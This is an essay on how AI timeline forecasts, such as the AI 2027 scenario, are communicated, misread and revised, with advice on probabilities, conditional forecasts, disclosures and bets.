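The authors bear most of the responsibility for the original misunderstanding, because they chose the title. The alternatives they considered included "What 2027 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo liked and which echoed his 2021 essay, and "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which doesn't mention a year. One member of the group later thought that only the title without a year would have been better. A defender of *AI 2027* replied that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. That may be true, but some of that attention probably came from people who took the year literally.

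Journalists were mostly responsible for the mistakes of January 2026, since the website stated whose inputs it was showing. But the AI Futures Project admits that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it has since changed the site to show Kokotajlo's inputs first.

Readers are harder to blame. Krishnan could have read the footnote, but a busy official will remember a title long after forgetting a footnote. Even specialists simplify forecasts this way. Tadepalli, who had studied METR's report closely, correctly quoted the group's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, then summed it up as a prediction of "superintelligence in 2027". Forecasters should expect other readers to do the same.

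Yet ten months after correcting the newspapers, Lifland and colleagues published a post titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they call a SAR in 2027 "likely" and assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. The title omits both the probability and the condition. "After all" also suggests that the group had once predicted 2027 and then retracted it, which is the story it had tried to correct in January.

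### Does a missed date destroy credibility?

Critics often accuse AI forecasters of crying wolf. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) lists earlier predictions by technology leaders, including Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years. Jones also complains that journalists repeat round numbers about extinction without asking for evidence, and thinks the public no longer knows what to believe.

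Gates's mistake about spam is almost no evidence about AI research. Jones also wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, and METR published such evidence four weeks later. But Jones is probably right that the public doesn't track each forecaster's record separately. One critic of the title *AI 2027*, who was part of the AI safety community, similarly complained that *AI 2027* had gained attention at the expense of more careful people, who would share the embarrassment if 2027 passed uneventfully.

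A miss does much more damage if the forecaster sounded certain. If a forecaster gives a SAR in 2027 a 55% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%, the absence of one that year favours the sceptic by only two to one, as in the example of Kokotajlo and Erdil. If the forecaster had exaggerated and sounded 95% sure, the same miss would favour the sceptic by 18 to one, which is nine times as strong. If a SAR does arrive, exaggerating only raises the evidence in the forecaster's favour from 5.5 to one to 9.5 to one.

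Some people defend exaggeration because they think listeners ignore words like "probably" and hear only "AGI is near" or "AGI is not near". Given that choice, they argue, it is safer to say that AGI is near. Others reply that the listeners who matter most can tell a probability from a certainty and will stop trusting someone who pretends to know the date. The reply is stronger, especially for researchers, who mostly talk to people who understand percentages.

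*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposes that people in AI safety seriously reconsider their focus on doom if January 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in June 2025. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a level chosen in advance. Without a date set in advance, people might respond to every quiet year by saying that AGI is still just around the corner.

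The first commenter to reply said 2028 was the wrong year, because most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. An uneventful 2027 would hardly count against those forecasts. That was a good objection in 2025, but the AI Futures Project has since said that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. January 2028 is now a reasonable time to question that group's forecast, but not Toby Ord's, whose median is 2038.

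"Much as it did" is also too vague to serve as a test, as Valentine more or less admits. AI has already solved math problems that few people in June 2025 expected it to solve so soon. One person could say that the situation has changed completely and another that most people's working lives have hardly changed, and both would be right.

### Can a forecast change what it predicts?

The belief that AGI is near may lead a company to hurry to build it first, or a government to slow everyone down. *AI 2027* was meant to make people take the danger seriously, but some readers may have come away thinking mainly about the race with China it describes. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When an interviewer asked him in 2025 about a pause in AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. One critic concluded that the scenario had completely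 failed to make the White House take a pause seriously.

That goes too far, since Vance might have said the same without reading it. Forecasts of short timelines have also led to proposals for slowing down AI development. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The title is so similar to *AI 2027* that some readers will probably mistake the target for a forecast.

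In late November Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, though one representative's call is far from becoming law. Officials may react more to what AI can already do than to forecasts. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House had dismissed fears about AI but began to reconsider after a new model appeared.

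These effects make a single probability ambiguous. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if someone does. If the chance of a slowdown is *s*, then:

*overall probability = 60% × (1 − s) + 10% × s*

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a short timeline at 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. With a 20% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 50%. If the published forecast alarms people enough to raise the chance of a slowdown to 50%, the overall probability falls to 35%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. Publishing the 60% and the 10% separately avoids this problem.

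Those two numbers are also more useful to a government. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who are told an event has a 20% chance of happening learn little about whether their actions would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies.

But a conditional forecast gives its author an excuse if it fails. If no SAR arrives in 2027, someone will say that the warnings worked. Valentine raised this problem in 2025 and asked people to decide in advance what they would expect to see if a prediction had been wrong and what they would see if it had prevented itself. For example, a forecaster could say that only a signed agreement or a measurable cut in the computing power used for training will count as a slowdown. If companies then kept increasing their computing power and still built no SAR, the forecaster couldn't claim that the warning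 had prevented it.

### What secrecy did to the debate

In the late 2010s many people who worried about AI thought it was dangerous to discuss timelines in public. Several leading organisations discouraged people from sharing what they knew. Jessica Taylor recalled someone discouraging her from writing a blog post about when AI would arrive, because a real conversation about it might make AI arrive sooner.

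One writer complained that this had produced an information cascade that was especially hard to correct. People believed in short timelines because respected figures seemed frightened, but those figures wouldn't explain why.

Secrecy also discouraged people with long timelines from explaining their reasons. The best argument that AGI is far away is often a list of abilities that AI lacks and that nobody is making progress on. A developer could use the same list as a research plan. So a careful sceptic might say only "I think it will take longer", which is unlikely to persuade anyone.

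People who kept quiet had some grounds for concern. One participant in these debates thought that discussing short timelines had contributed to research on how AI improves with scale, and so to OpenAI's decision to build much larger models, but still thought that public discussion had done more good than harm. Another realised in about 2014 that methods for changing the style of a picture might work on music, and didn't see a paper on the idea until 2018. A blog post might have led someone to try it sooner, but there is no way of knowing.

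The debate produced a useful distinction between stating a forecast and revealing a method that could lead to AGI. Saying "I give AGI a 30% chance by 2030" helps developers very little, while saying "AGI is near because this neglected method will work" might help them a lot, especially with new evidence for the method. Most current forecasts rely on benchmark scores, revenue and surveys of company staff, which the leading developers know better than anyone, so outsiders have much less reason to keep quiet than they did in 2017. The companies now hold the most important secrets, as the redactions in METR's report show.

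### Why dissent is costly on both sides

People who believe that AI may kill them within a few years find it hard to discuss the evidence calmly. Some in the AI safety community say that colleagues treat arguments about timelines as weapons, and that it is hard to persuade anyone there that AGI might be further away. Kokotajlo wrote in November that he was "scared, sad, and angry", according to Mother Jones. This is honest, but it makes disagreeing with him feel unkind.

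Valentine argues that the community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. Fear is useful in a house fire, but over decades it exhausts people, and Valentine has seen it lead to deceit about what projects were for and to contempt for outsiders. Valentine also suggests, while acknowledging that this is hard to test, that some people express a much older personal distress through talk of AI doom. That claim doesn't help anyone judge when a SAR will arrive, and neither would a believer's claim that sceptics are in denial.

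People who say they fear extinction from AI risk ridicule outside the AI safety community. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking, at a talk by a left-wing critic of technology, why activists who fear extinction and activists who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. A researcher in that room who privately gave short timelines a 20% chance would have had good reason not to mention it.

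It would help if people could accept some claims about short timelines and reject others. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast it will get there. A sceptic can agree that AI will do more and more of AI research but doubt that this will lead to superintelligence within three years. The two sides then disagree about speed, and neither has to dismiss the other as crazy.

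### Better habits, and what they cost

Naming the milestone prevents some of the worst misunderstandings. In November Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to 12 months. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who found this confusing, because some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others mean a gradual loss of influence. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) distinguishes predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 from predicting that AI will have defeated every safeguard and killed everyone by then. Each step from the first prediction to the second needs its own argument. But precision brings jargon, and few people outside the field know what a SAR is. A precise milestone also may not be the event they care about.

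Numbers are clearer than words such as "likely". In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers varied from 20% to 80%. Giving a range is as important as giving a median, because a median alone sounds like a fixed date.

Numbers can look more reliable than they are. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he says anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". By November, Common Dreams was repeating the figure without this caveat.

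Qualifications can also hide the message. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated about a 20% chance that, within a year, problems with AI would stop people from living normally, possibly because they were dead. Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris buried this estimate in paragraphs of dry qualifiers. Shlegeris could have solved most of the problem by giving the probability in the first sentence and the qualifications after it.

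Anyone who writes a scenario should label it as one and say which parts are predictions. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors chose what they thought most likely for the main events but had to invent many details. He thinks they gave the particular goals of the scenario's AIs only a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Readers can't tell the predictions from the invented details. Marking them in the story would make it less gripping, but the authors could list them in an appendix.

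Forecasters should also say how much of a number comes from deference. Lifland has been unusually open about this. In 2024, his median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was partly because he had spent a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. Giving separate numbers with and without deference, however, makes it more likely that someone will quote the wrong one. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* is reluctant to give any numbers, partly because probabilities encourage people to copy each other and to form shallow alliances around a number. That is a real danger, but groups can also form around "soon" or "not soon", which are harder to check than probabilities.

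Writers can easily declare their interests, and journalists already do. Platformer opens its column by saying that the writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. At the end of its article on AI safety, Mother Jones notes that its parent company is suing OpenAI. The article also mentions that Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who give two of its three most alarming quotations, are married to each other. Their marriage is a reason not to treat their warnings as entirely independent, though it doesn't make either of them wrong. However, opponents may use a disclosure as an excuse to ignore the argument.

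It also helps for forecasters to say in advance what would change their minds. Anthropic has predicted AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the company never made the probability clear, since some of its statements sound like more than 50% and others don't. The post predicts that Anthropic will be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. It also forecasts what AI will be able to do by then, including succeeding more often than not on tasks that take a skilled research engineer a full day. Readers will be able to check both forecasts. A public test like this can embarrass the forecaster, and AI may pass it without coming close to the real milestone.

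Revisions in either direction deserve as much publicity as the original forecast. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April 2026, three months after newspapers had reported a delay, it used the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Tadepalli published his doubts about METR's result within three weeks of endorsing it. Forecasters who publicize revisions will be described as having "postponed" something or changed their story. A dated list of all their past forecasts, like the one the AI Futures Project published for Kokotajlo and Lifland, makes that accusation easier to answer.

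### When is a bet useful?

People who bet on a forecast have to agree on the event and the date, and that agreement is often the most useful part of the bet. One reader wanted to bet against Scott Alexander's forecast that AI would take over half of knowledge-work jobs, but first they had to settle what knowledge work is and whether newly created jobs count. Most bets are too small to prove much, and someone who turns down a large one may simply be unable to afford the loss.

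Bets on catastrophe work badly because nobody can collect after the world ends. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to get round this in 2017. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky's side of the bet makes sense for anyone who gives a catastrophe more than a 50% chance. But someone who could invest the $100 at 5.5% above inflation would have about $200 after 13 years, so they could expect to break even while thinking a catastrophe impossible.

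Bets on milestones have a milder version of the same problem. A person who expects AI to transform the economy may think that money won in 2030 will be worth very little, or that everyone will have plenty of it. Registering a forecast on a public site avoids this, because the reward is a record of accuracy. But the forecaster has to accept the site's definition of the milestone, and gets little credit if nobody checks the forecast later.

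### Rewriting a vague forecast

Suppose a researcher tells a journalist, "AGI is coming in 2028, and everyone inside the labs knows it." Following these habits, the same researcher might say:

> I think there is a 25% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers, meaning that a leading company would rather have the AI than a team of the world's best researchers working without it. 2028 is the most likely single year, but my median is 2031, and my 80% range runs from the end of 2027 to 2050. These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Allowing for a deliberate slowdown, I would lower the 25% to 21%. Going only by evidence I have examined myself, I would say 15% instead of 25%. I went higher because METR has seen data inside Anthropic that I haven't. I own no shares in AI companies, but one of them paid for some of my research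 last year. This autumn, OpenAI's models could do 80% of the company's own tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. If that length is still below 30 minutes in June 2027, I will lower my 25% to about 15%. If it is above four hours, I will raise my forecast to about 40%. I have registered the forecast on a public site, and I will publish an update every January even if I have to admit I was wrong.

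The 21% comes from allowing for a one in five chance of a slowdown that would cut the probability from 25% to 5%. The claim about what everyone in the labs knows was removed because the researcher couldn't support it. Readers can also now see that the researcher, who had said AGI "is coming in 2028", thinks it will probably come later.

The new version has weaknesses too. OpenAI might stop publishing the figures. Few people will read 200 words of probabilities, so the researcher also needs a sentence that a journalist can quote, such as "I think there's a one in four chance that AI will replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2028." If the journalist has to shorten it, the researcher should ask them to keep the "one in four".
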